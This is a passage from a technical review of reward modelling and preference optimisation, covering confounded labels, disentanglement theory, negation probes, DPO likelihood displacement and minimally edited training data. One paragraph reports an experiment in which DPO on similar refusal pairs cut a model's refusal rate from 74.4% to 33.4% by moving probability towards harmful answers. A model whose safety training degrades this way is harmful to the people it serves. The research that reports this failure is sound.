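The response with the higher reward was always labeled as preferred, and ties were broken at random. Four training sets of 15,000 pairs each differed in how strongly the differences in truthfulness and instruction-following were correlated (0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9). A small neural network learned to predict the labels from fixed internal representations of Llama-3-8B, without the scores as input. One test set had the same correlation as the training data. A shifted test set contained only conflicting pairs,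 in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

| Correlation in training | Conflicting pairs expected in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The second column follows from a formula in the paper, $\tfrac{1}{2} - \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, which assumes normally distributed differences with correlation $\rho$. Conflicting pairs show how labellers trade one quality against the other. When the same response is better on both qualities, any positive weights predict the right label.

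Accuracy on similar pairs fell by less than two points across the table, so an ordinary held-out test would barely have shown the problem. The conflicting pairs were harder even without any correlation, presumably because opposing qualities leave smaller reward differences. The correlation further reduced accuracy on them from 64.5% to 57.8%. The two qualities have a correlation of 0.63 in the full UltraFeedback dataset, so the row for 0.6 is close to ordinary practice.

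Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that this experiment doesn't strictly violate latent positivity. Some conflicting pairs remain even at a correlation of 0.9, so unlimited data would still identify the reward. Accuracy drops because the dataset has too few informative pairs.

The responses in this experiment were whole, unedited texts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting pairs that differ in a single latent factor, but such pairs would have been of limited use here. When labels are free of noise, the more truthful of two otherwise equal responses is preferred whether truthfulness has a weight of ¼ or ¾. Single-factor edits would therefore show that truthfulness matters, but not how much it matters relative to instruction-following. Learning the relative weight requires either noisy labels, whose rate of disagreement indicates the size of the difference, or edits that improve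 one quality and worsen the other.

### When labellers' aims depend on the prompt

A second experiment by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar deals with confounding. In HH-RLHF, labellers judged helpfulness on prompts that ask for help and harmlessness on prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. An extended version of the dataset adds synthetic labels for the other criterion, such as which response to a provocative prompt is more helpful.

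The researchers trained on sets of 30,000 pairs in which the aim matched the type of prompt between 50% and 100% of the time. They compared three reward models, all of which received the labeller's aim:

- The base model took the aim as an extra input.
- A two-headed model computed one representation of the text and passed it to a separate scoring network for each aim.
- An adversarial model had the same two heads, but its training also penalised the representation if another network could work out the aim from it.

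The table gives their accuracy on mismatched test pairs, such as provocative prompts with helpfulness labels.

| Training pairs with matching aim | Base | Two-headed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

On matching test pairs, the trend was the opposite. As the share of matching pairs rose, the base model improved from 60.9% to 64.1% and the adversarial model from 66.3% to 68.4%. A developer who tested only on matching pairs would have concluded that confounding did no harm.

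The adversarial model was 3 points ahead of the base model when 10% of the training pairs were mismatched, but slightly behind it when none were. Its design thus helped it use a small number of informative pairs but couldn't make up for having none. The experiment also gave the models information that developers seldom have, since users don't normally state their aims. One-token edits would not have helped, because they don't change the link between a labeller's aim and the type of prompt.

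### Learning the factors from pairs

So far the researcher has supplied the list of factors. A reward model has to form its own factors from text, and unpaired examples cannot determine them without further assumptions. Pairs in which only a few factors change can reveal more about them. Researchers have proved several theorems about this, mostly with images in mind.

Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, consider pairs of images that share some factors, such as an object's colour or position, and differ in $k$ others. The learner knows $k$ but not which factors changed. Their theorem assumes that the factors are continuous and independent of each other, and that a smooth, invertible function maps them to images. Each factor must also sometimes be the only one that two pairs both leave unchanged. Unlimited pairs then determine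 every factor, up to their order and a one-to-one rescaling of each.

If there are more than three factors, the last condition, taken literally, excludes data in which every pair changes a single factor, because any two such pairs share several unchanged factors. Two later theorems cover single-factor changes.

In *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022) allow the factors to influence one another. They assume pairs from before and after an intervention that overrides the usual causes of at most one factor. If every factor is sometimes the target and all factors are real-valued, the pairs determine both the factors and the graph of causes between them, again up to order and rescaling. The pairs don't determine the direction of each factor's scale. In one illustration, a variable for whether a given stone is standing works as well as one for whether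 it has fallen.

The restriction to real numbers matters when the factor is correctness, because an answer is usually either right or wrong. In an experiment with simulated images of a robot arm pressing light switches, the method of Brehmer and colleagues worked reliably when the lights varied continuously in brightness, but had difficulty separating the factors when the lights were only on or off.

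*Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations* (Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio, 2022) studies the closest analogue to a one-token edit, a change to a single latent factor. The paper assumes nothing about how the factors are distributed except that they are continuous, but it requires each kind of change to shift them by the same amount in every example. Changes to one factor at a time then determine the factors up to order, scale and offset.

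If a change always affects a block of factors together, the learner can separate that block from the others but recovers only mixtures of the factors inside it. For example, if an agent moves one of two balls at a time and always changes both its horizontal and its vertical position, the learner can separate the balls but not the two directions. If the agent also makes moves that change both balls' horizontal positions together, the new block overlaps each ball's block in the horizontal position, which the learner can then isolate. This result requires the learner to know which changes affect the same block. In simulations by Ahuja and colleagues with single-factor changes, the average correlation between true and recovered factors was 0.99 when every example underwent all the changes. When each example underwent only one change, the correlation fell to between 0.82 and 0.88 with 20 factors.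 When the changes affected overlapping blocks of two factors, the correlation was between 0.81 and 0.99.

The same problem arises inside language models. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) shows that if a method recovers concepts only as linear mixtures, an adjustment meant to change one concept may change all of them.

None of these theorems uses preference labels. Even if their assumptions held for the boiling-water answers, the result would be a set of unnamed coordinates, one of which tracks correctness. Someone would have to inspect examples to find out which one, and would then need preference labels to estimate how much each coordinate contributes to the reward.

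*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) presents a theorem that, under conditions it calls invariance, variability and sufficiency, a reward model's learned representation determines the reward-relevant factors up to an invertible transformation. This separates those factors as a group from the spurious ones, but not from each other. If labellers reward both correctness and familiarity, both are reward-relevant. Familiarity is spurious only in the sense that the developer didn't want it to count, which the labels don't record.

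### Inserting "not"

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, study sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". Inserting "not" after "is" leaves every other word the same, but it changes both the sentence's truth and its polarity (whether it is affirmative or negated). If the response continues "So French law applies there", that sentence no longer follows. A labeller who prefers the original may be reacting to any of these three changes.

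Inserting "not" makes true sentences false and false sentences true, so we can use it to separate these reasons. The table compares the version without "not" in the first sentence with the version that has it. A 1 means only the version without "not" has the attribute, and −1 means only the version with "not" has it.

| Response, with the edited word in brackets | True | Affirmative | Fits the next sentence |
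|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is [not] in France. So French law applies there. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is [not] in Australia. So Australian law applies there. | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is [not] in Australia. So Australian law does not apply there. | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose only one attribute matters, and it has a weight of 2. If that attribute is truth, labellers choose the version without "not" 88% of the time in the first row and 12% in the other two. If it is fit with the next sentence, the figures are 88%, 88% and 12%, and if it is polarity, they are 88% in all three rows. The three pairs together therefore distinguish these cases, which the first pair alone can't do. They still can't separate a preference for affirmative sentences from a preference for shorter ones, since "not" always adds a word, but this doesn't affect the estimate for truth.

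Poulis and colleagues found a related confusion inside language models. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal representations, to tell true affirmative sentences from false ones. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative sentences from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, they classified negated sentences almost exactly backwards, rating false ones as true. A probe that checked whether a sentence's city and country belong together and ignored "not" would make the same mistakes. By the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of sentence.

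*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that models react internally to negation even though they often answer negated prompts wrongly. A reward model that computes its score from the end of the network may therefore have information about the negation available, but it may not use it.

A second edit, replacing "France" with "Australia", changes whether the sentence is true and whether the city and country match, but not its polarity. Inserting "not" changes truth and polarity but not the match. Truth is the only property both edits change, much as the moves of the balls overlap in one coordinate. The theorem of Ahuja and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because truth is not continuous and neither edit always shifts it in the same direction.

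Truth also depends entirely on the other two attributes. These sentences are true if the names match and the sentence is affirmative, or if the names don't match and the sentence is negated. No affirmative sentence with matching names can be false, so latent positivity fails. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of how small language models represent truth, puts each fact into all four forms, true and false, affirmative and negated. Comparisons among the four forms determine separate weights for truth, polarity and match if the three contributions add up. But there are only three independent score differences, so the three weights can fit any preference rates between 0 and 100%, and the labels can't test whether the contributions add up.

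Attributing the preference to truth therefore depends mostly on the assumptions about attributes. Developers can deal with confounding by assigning pairs at random, and they can improve latent positivity by varying prompts and edits. They can partly check consistency by comparing different edits that make a sentence true. Latent sufficiency is harder to check, because some attribute missing from the list may change whenever truth does. Lin and colleagues bound the resulting error in an estimated effect:

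$$|\text{bias}| \le \sigma\,\nu\,C_Y\,C_D$$

$\sigma$ measures how badly the listed attributes predict the outcome, and $\nu$ grows as the rest of the text more nearly determines the attribute of interest. The analyst can estimate both from data. A fuller description of the text tends to reduce $\sigma$ but increase $\nu$, and in the Paris sentences a description that includes polarity and match determines truth completely. $C_Y$ and $C_D$ express how much the missing attributes could add to predictions of the outcome and to the weights used to balance the comparison, respectively. The analyst has to choose these two values because the data do not determine them.

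## How the form of the reward model changes what one token teaches

When several reward functions fit the labels, the one that training produces depends on how the reward model computes its score and which of its parameters training changes. Two reward models that start from the same language model and train on the same pair, with "100 °C" preferred to "90 °C", can therefore score "110 °C" differently.

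### Two ways to compute a score

An explicit reward model multiplies the language model's representation of the prompt and response, a list of numbers $h(x,y)$, by a list of learned weights $u$:

$$r_{\text{EX}}(x,y) = u \cdot h(x,y)$$

An implicit reward model has no separate scoring weights. Its score depends on how much more or less probable the response has become relative to the reference model:

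$$r_{\text{IM}}(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method introduced in 2023, trains a language model as an implicit reward model. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the derivation, which starts from the RLHF objective. If a language model could represent any probability distribution, the best one for a given reward $r$ would be

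$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two responses' scores. DPO can therefore use the implicit score directly in the Bradley-Terry loss, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues prove that DPO is no longer strictly equivalent to RLHF when training has constraints such as early stopping.

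Suppose the reference model gives "100 °C" a probability of 0.30 and "90 °C" a probability of 0.10, and training changes these to 0.45 and 0.05. With $\beta = 1$, the implicit scores are $\log 1.5$ and $\log 0.5$. Their difference is about 1.10, which corresponds to 75% of labellers choosing "100 °C".

In an explicit reward model, a one-token edit changes the score only through the representation of the finished response. An implicit model's score depends on the log-probability of the response, which is a sum over its tokens, each predicted from the text before it. The tokens before the edit contribute equally to both responses, so they cancel when the two scores are subtracted. The tokens after the edit are also identical in both responses, but they don't cancel because the model predicts them from different preceding text.

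### One training step

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) calculate how one training step on a pair changes the score of a response outside the training set. They assume the representations stay fixed, so training changes only the weights $u$ in the explicit model and only the unembedding matrix in the implicit model. The unembedding matrix has one row of weights per token and turns a representation into next-token probabilities.

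For the explicit model, the score of a new response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ changes by

$$\Delta r_{\text{EX}}(\bar x, \bar y) = \eta\, g\; h(\bar x, \bar y) \cdot \big[h(x,y_c) - h(x,y_r)\big]$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the probability the model currently assigns to the wrong choice. The new response's reward rises if its representation points in the direction the edit moved the old response's representation.

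Suppose the representation has two numbers, one for truth and one for size, and replacing 90 with 100 changes it by (1, 0.5). If the weights start at zero, $g = 0.5$, and one step with a learning rate of 0.2 sets them to (0.1, 0.05). In a new pair, such as 0 against 10 for the freezing point of water, the correct number is smaller. If the correct response differs from the wrong one by (1, −1), its reward is now higher by 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05.

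If the same edit instead moves the representation by (0.5, 1), one step sets the weights to (0.05, 0.1), and the correct response to the new question scores 0.05 lower than the incorrect one. The text, label and training procedure are the same, but the representation records size on a larger scale than truth, and the explicit model gives more weight to whichever feature moves the representation further.

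Repeating the step on the same pair makes the weight vector longer without changing its direction, but adding a second training pair can change the direction. Suppose another edit makes an answer correct but smaller, moving the representation by (0.5, −1). The two pairs' effects on the size weight then cancel, and only the weight on truth grows.

The calculation for the implicit model is simplest when each response is a single token. For any two tokens $a$ and $b$,

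$$\log \pi(a \mid x) - \log \pi(b \mid x) = (U_a - U_b) \cdot h(x)$$

where $U_a$ and $U_b$ are the tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix and $h(x)$ represents the prompt alone. Training on "100" over "90" moves the row for "100" towards $h(x)$ and the row for "90" away from it. All other rows stay where they were, so the difference between the scores of "110" and "80" remains exactly zero.

Razin and colleagues prove this, assuming fixed representations, one-token training responses, a sufficiently small learning rate, and data that both kinds of model can fit perfectly. On pairs of tokens that never appeared in the training responses, the implicit model's accuracy stays at 50% however long it trains, because it scores each pair as a tie and a tie counts as half correct.

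The explicit model's weights converge in direction to the maximum-margin solution, the shortest vector $u^*$ that satisfies

$$u^* \cdot \big[h(x,y_c) - h(x,y_r)\big] \ge 1 \quad \text{for every training pair}$$

After enough training, the explicit model correctly ranks every test pair that $u^*$ ranks correctly. In the example, $u^*$ is (0.8, 0.4) for the first representation, which gives the new pair a margin of 0.4, and (0.4, 0.8) for the second, which gives it a margin of −0.4. The theorem shows that an explicit model can generalise from one-token pairs to unseen tokens, but the representation determines whether it generalises by truth or by size.

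For longer responses, the implicit update compares every token of the new response with every token of the chosen and rejected ones. A token that matches one in the chosen response raises the new response's score if the contexts are similar. A different token in a similar context can lower it, especially if each token would have been likely in the other's place, so rewarding "100 °C" can lower the score of "one hundred degrees".

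### Paraphrases and new subjects

Razin and colleagues tested this prediction while training all the parameters. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, and wrote four chosen responses expressing agreement and four rejected responses expressing disagreement. They trained both kinds of reward model from four small language models and then replaced the responses with paraphrases.

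Both kinds of model had 100% accuracy on the original responses. On the paraphrases, the explicit models still had 100% accuracy, while the implicit models had about 2%. This is far below chance, so the implicit models preferred disagreement when the responses were reworded. The paraphrases changed whole responses, but the result is also relevant to one-token edits because it shows that an implicit model can fit a pair perfectly and still reverse the preference when the same answers are worded differently.

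A larger experiment used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One set of reward models was trained on UltraFeedback and another on RewardMATH, a collection of mathematical solutions. The rewording test for the UltraFeedback models used paraphrases and translations into French and Spanish, and the new subjects were mathematics and code. The rewording test for the RewardMATH models used another set of mathematics problems, and the new subjects were general chat and code.

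| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | New wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | New subject | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | New subject | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models did better on new wording, but the implicit models did as well or better on new subjects. Dependence on particular tokens therefore doesn't explain every difference between them, and Razin and colleagues don't explain the implicit models' advantage on new subjects.

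The researchers did rule out one other explanation for the implicit models' weakness, which is that these models also generate text and so might struggle wherever writing a correct answer is harder than checking one. They trained both kinds of model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit models never generated a valid route, but they identified the valid one in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit models.

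### When the representation moves too

The 50% theorem depends on fixed representations. If training also changes the prompt's representation, a one-token pair can affect every token in the vocabulary. Razin, Malladi and colleagues had already studied this case in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They trained three language models with DPO, each time on a single prompt with chosen and rejected responses of one token each.

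The probability of the chosen token fell in every run. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of it went to harmless variants such as "yes" and "Yes" with a leading space.

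Training moves the prompt's representation in the direction $U_c - U_r$, the difference between the rows of the chosen and rejected tokens. Any other token whose row points the same way also gains. Suppose the rows place "Yes", "No" and "Never" at 1, −1 and −2 on a scale from negative to affirmative, and "No" is chosen over "Never". The direction is then +1, so training raises "Yes", lowers "No" and lowers "Never" even more. "No" has gained relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" now has a higher implicit reward than either.

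The same could happen with numbers. If the rows for 90, 100 and 110 lie in order of size, a preference for 100 over 90 moves the representation towards larger numbers, and 110 gains more than 100 does. Training also changes the rows for 90 and 100, so the final ranking depends on the sizes of the two effects. An implicit model can therefore generalise from a one-token pair, but it may learn to favour larger numbers when the labeller chose 100 because it was correct.

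Razin, Malladi and colleagues prove that the chosen token's log-probability falls faster, or rises more slowly, the larger the following quantity is:

$$U_c \cdot U_r + \sum_{z \ne c,\,r} \pi(z \mid x)\; U_z \cdot (U_c - U_r)$$

The first term is large when the two tokens have similar rows, as near-synonyms may. The second is large when likely alternatives lie in the direction of the preference. The side effects can therefore be worse when the two tokens are close in meaning.

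### Pairs that are almost the same

DPO determines only the difference between two implicit scores. In the earlier example, the difference was 1.10 after "100 °C" rose from 0.30 to 0.45 and "90 °C" fell from 0.10 to 0.05. It would also be 1.10 if both probabilities fell, to 0.03 and 0.0033. Other responses would then share 97% of the probability, up from 60% before training.

In *Smaug* (2024), Pal and colleagues linked such falls to pairs at small edit distance, which a few insertions, deletions or replacements would make identical. The falls can come from the words after the edit. Suppose the responses are "100 °C at sea level" and "90 °C at sea level", and the model gives "sea" a probability of 0.9 after the first beginning and 0.6 after the second. DPO pushes the word's probability up in the chosen response and down in the rejected one, each with a strength proportional to one minus its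 current probability. The downward push is therefore four times as strong (0.4 against 0.1). If the model represents the two beginnings almost identically, both pushes act on nearly the same parameters, and "sea" becomes less likely even in the chosen response. In a long response, many such decreases can outweigh the gain at the edited token.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves a related result for a simplified language model that ignores word order. Training on a single pair steadily lowers an upper bound on the chosen response's probability and moves probability towards strings containing only the tokens that most distinguish the chosen response from the rejected one. If the only difference is that the chosen response has 100 where the rejected one has 90, these are strings such as "100 100 100".

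Pal and colleagues' remedy, DPO-Positive, subtracts a penalty inside the DPO loss whenever the chosen response becomes less probable than it was under the reference model:

$$-\log \sigma\Big( r_{\text{IM}}(x,y_c) - r_{\text{IM}}(x,y_r) - \beta\lambda \max\Big(0,\ \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi(y_c \mid x)}\Big)\Big)$$

If the probability of "100 °C" has fallen from 0.30 to 0.03, the penalty with $\beta = 1$ and $\lambda = 5$ is about 11.5. This lowers the difference from a satisfactory 1.10 to −10.4, so the loss pushes the probability of the chosen response back up. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) reports that DPO-Positive outperformed plain DPO in experiments, particularly on pairs with a small edit distance. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) objects that the penalty applies only below the reference probability and that DPO-Positive otherwise has the same problem as DPO.

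Edit distance predicted these falls poorly in ordinary data. Razin, Malladi and colleagues divided UltraFeedback pairs by edit distance and trained on groups of 512. The chosen responses became more probable in almost every group. A different measure, which compares the model's internal representations summed over all the tokens of each response, ranked the groups exactly by how far the probability of the chosen responses fell. This shows that kinds of similarity other than wording also matter. But ordinary datasets may contain few pairs as close as a one-token edit, so the result doesn't rule out Pal and colleagues' explanation for such pairs.

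Similarity of meaning undermined safety training in an experiment by the same team. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training lowered the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% because it moved probability away from the preferred refusals and towards harmful answers. Adding a term that directly rewards the chosen response prevented the drop. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the least similar representations raised the refusal rate further.

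The problem also appears in later studies. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows that when a small model is trained on HH-RLHF, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fall, even as the gap between them widens.

### The case for minimal contrast

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found in 2024 that revised answers could be better training data than independently written ones, although the results above seem to count against small edits. They compared four datasets built from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. In their own dataset, CLAIR, GPT-4-turbo revised an answer from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the revision counted as preferred. In two others, a judge chose between two answers, both written by Llama in the "on-policy" dataset and by other models in the "off-policy" dataset. In the last, "Stronger Preferred", GPT-4-turbo wrote a new answer, which counted as preferred to Llama's.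 Comparing this dataset with CLAIR tests whether CLAIR's benefit comes from the similarity between the paired answers or just from the stronger writer.

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset with several objectives. One of them, APO-zero, replaces the DPO loss with

$$-\sigma\big(r_{\text{IM}}(x,y_c)\big) + \sigma\big(r_{\text{IM}}(x,y_r)\big)$$

This rewards a rise in the chosen response and a fall in the rejected one separately, so any fall in the chosen response raises its own term of the loss. The table gives the change in score on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers, averaged over 18 checkpoints.

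| Dataset | Edit distance in characters | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 1,108 | −1.7 | +2.9 |
| On-policy judge | 1,258 | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| Off-policy judge | 1,203 | −0.7 | −2.0 |
| Stronger Preferred | 1,607 | −6.9 | −2.7 |

CLAIR with APO-zero also had the best single checkpoint, which gained 7.65 points and closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4-turbo. CLAIR outperformed Stronger Preferred under both objectives, which supports the argument for close contrast, but under plain DPO CLAIR did worse than either judged dataset. On a second version of the benchmark, DPO gave almost the same average gain with CLAIR as with the judged datasets, while APO-zero again did best with CLAIR. The benefit of revision thus depended on an objective that directly supports the chosen response, as expected if training on close pairs tends to lower that response's probability.

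CLAIR's average edit distance is also only 12% below that of the on-policy pairs. The experiment therefore supports revising answers over writing new ones, but provides little evidence about single-token edits.

A revised pair must also contain an answer worth imitating. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) shows that if the data include no high-reward responses, their reward may not be identifiable, and DPO has no direct signal to make them more likely. If a pair only corrects a number in a poor explanation, the model learns to prefer the corrected version but gets no example of a good explanation.

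### Weighing distance against value

If both very similar and very different pairs cause trouble, a developer needs some way to balance closeness against the size of the improvement. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose a ratio:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(m) - 0.5}{e + p + 1}$$

Here $m$ is the difference between the two responses' scores under an existing reward model, $e$ is the number of token edits between them, and $p$ is the difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. The ratio is high when a small change brings a large improvement.

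Across models trained on different datasets, the average DCRM of the training data had a correlation of 0.59 with improvement on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended instructions. Edit distance alone had a correlation of −0.51, and score difference alone had one of 0.43. Huang and Goyal then sampled several responses to each prompt and chose the pair with the highest DCRM. Compared with choosing the pair with the largest score difference, this reduced the average edit distance from 434 to 356 tokens and raised the length-controlled win rate from 22.8% to 24.8% for LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct.

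The ablation on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat is more informative about small edits. Training on pairs with high DCRM raised the win rate from the untrained model's 12.6% to 22.4%. When the researchers ignored the score difference and chose the closest pairs, the win rate reached only 14.8%. Choosing pairs by closeness alone removes useful differences along with irrelevant ones. Dropping edit distance from the formula raised the win rate to 24.0% but lowered the result on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, from 16.1% to 14.6%.

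One-token pairs would score very high on this measure. A pair with $e = 1$ and $p = 3$ scores about 92 times as high as a pair with the same score difference and the average distances in the original LLaMA-2 data ($e = 427$ and $p = 32$). But the score difference in the numerator comes from a reward model. If that model gives higher scores to larger numbers, changing 90 °C to 500 °C produces a large score increase from one token, and the pair would get a high DCRM score.

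Huang and Goyal also asked GPT-4o-mini to name the three most prominent differences between the responses in a sample of pairs, and between the trained models' answers and the originals. Differences that were more common in the training pairs tended to be more common in the trained model's answers. This held for both relevant features, such as helpfulness, and irrelevant ones, such as writing style.

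### Objectives that weight individual tokens

A developer can also keep the pairs and change how the loss treats their tokens. *TD-DPO* (2026) distinguishes methods that weight tokens from methods that select a few tokens and ignore the rest. These methods aim to keep irrelevant tokens from diluting the training signal. *PORT* (2026) uses token weights to handle wrong labels, and estimates each token's relative quality from the model's outputs across a batch of training examples.

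*GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) weights only the tokens of the rejected response. It compares the parameter change that would make each token more likely with the change that would make the chosen response more likely. If the two changes point in similar directions, penalising the token would also make the chosen response less likely, so the token gets a lower weight. The weights range from about 0.27 to 0.73. In the sea-level example, the word "sea" in the rejected response might get a weight near 0.27. The downward push would then shrink from 0.4 to about 0.11, and the upward push of 0.1 would almost cancel it.

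The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on about 209,000 pairs. GAW-PO averaged 42.0% on 11 benchmarks, compared with 41.0% for DPO and 41.3% for TIS-DPO, the best of the other token-weighting methods. GAW-PO did worse than DPO on some benchmarks, including GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Its advantage grew when the researchers lowered $\beta$ to 0.002, which lets the model move much further from the reference model. DPO then lost almost all its performance, while GAW-PO rose to 47.8%. Random or uniform weights with the same average did worse, so the benefit doesn't come just from a weaker penalty.

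*TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies the Bradley-Terry model at every position. Its objective compares the next token of the chosen response with the next token of the rejected response, each given the beginning of its own response. Once the beginnings differ, one may already be better than the other, so the method includes a correction that depends only on the beginnings. Without it, the objective could credit "sea" with an advantage that came from "100". For Llama 3 8B, the better of the method's two versions averaged 70.5% on six benchmarks, against 66.2% for DPO and 67.9% for TDPO, an earlier token-level method.

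Both experiments used ordinary pairs of whole responses, where the methods must identify which tokens matter. A one-token pair shows where the responses differ, so weighting tokens can at most keep the label from affecting the words around the edit. A penalty on "90" makes that token less likely whether the labeller rejected it as false, too small, too short or unfamiliar.

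## What text classifiers learned from minimally edited examples

Token weights cannot supply the reason for a label, but text classification researchers tried to put more of that reason into the data. They asked people to edit a text just enough to change its correct label, so that the edit would mark the words the label depends on. They then tested whether classifiers, programs that assign each text to a class such as "positive" or "negative", had learned to use those words.

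### Revising a text until its label changes

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, hired online workers to make positive film reviews negative and negative ones positive, while keeping them coherent and changing nothing unnecessary. One worker changed "worst ever scenes" to "wildest ever scenes" and a rating of 3 stars to 8. Each revision took about five minutes. The dataset has 2,440 reviews with one revision each, including 1,707 pairs for training and 488 for testing.

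The team also collected revisions for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Each original has four revisions, two of the premise and two of the hypothesis, so the 1,666 training originals have 6,664 revisions. Some edits change a single word. Replacing "three" with "many" in the hypothesis "The lady has three children" turns a contradiction into an entailment when the premise mentions a lady with a baby and four other children.

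The table gives the accuracy of two review classifiers. The support vector machine (SVM) adds up a learned weight for each word, and BERT is a language model already trained on a large amount of other text.

| Training reviews | SVM, originals | SVM, revisions | BERT, originals | BERT, revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 revisions | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
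| Both together | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| About 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The SVM trained on originals did no better than chance on revisions. It had learned to associate "romantic" with positive reviews and "horror" with negative ones, but the workers kept such words when they reversed a review's sentiment. "Romantic" therefore tends to appear in negative reviews among the revisions. It appears about equally often under both labels in the combined set, so it no longer predicts the label.

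Models trained on the combined set also did better in most tests on other kinds of text. BERT's accuracy on Amazon reviews was 85.1%, compared with 80.0% after training on the same number of original reviews, and it gained about 4 points on both Twitter posts and Yelp reviews.

However, a revision doesn't identify every word a label depends on. It shows one way to reverse the label, and a long review usually offers several. Kaushik and colleagues compared two workers' revisions of each review and found that, on average, both workers had changed only 25.5% of the places that either had changed. The overlap fell from 41.6% for the shortest reviews to 16.2% for the longest.

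### Edited examples as tests

Researchers can also use small edits only for testing. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked specialists to edit examples from ten existing test sets, usually so that the correct answer changed. The edited versions of one example form a contrast set. A model is consistent on the set if it answers the original and every edited version correctly.

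Consistency is a stricter measure than accuracy. If a single edit reverses a yes-or-no label, a model that ignores the edited word gets one of the two versions right, so its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is zero.

| Test | Original accuracy | Accuracy on edits | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
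| Order of events | 73.2% | 63.3% | 40.6% |
| Attachment of a phrase | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

Some of the edits to the order of events change only about one token. In a sentence about an astronaut who "followed a normal progression once she was picked", replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order. In the last row, the parser had to attach a phrase to either a verb or a noun. The "with" phrase belongs to "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but to "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". The parser seldom changed the attachment when the phrase changed.

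The edited examples were not simply harder. People scored 94.3% on original film reviews and 93.9% on edited ones, though on one reading test they scored 6.8 points lower on the edited examples. Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can reveal a model's errors but cannot show that it has none, since it may pass every edit the specialists thought of and still fail on others.

### The same number of ordinary examples

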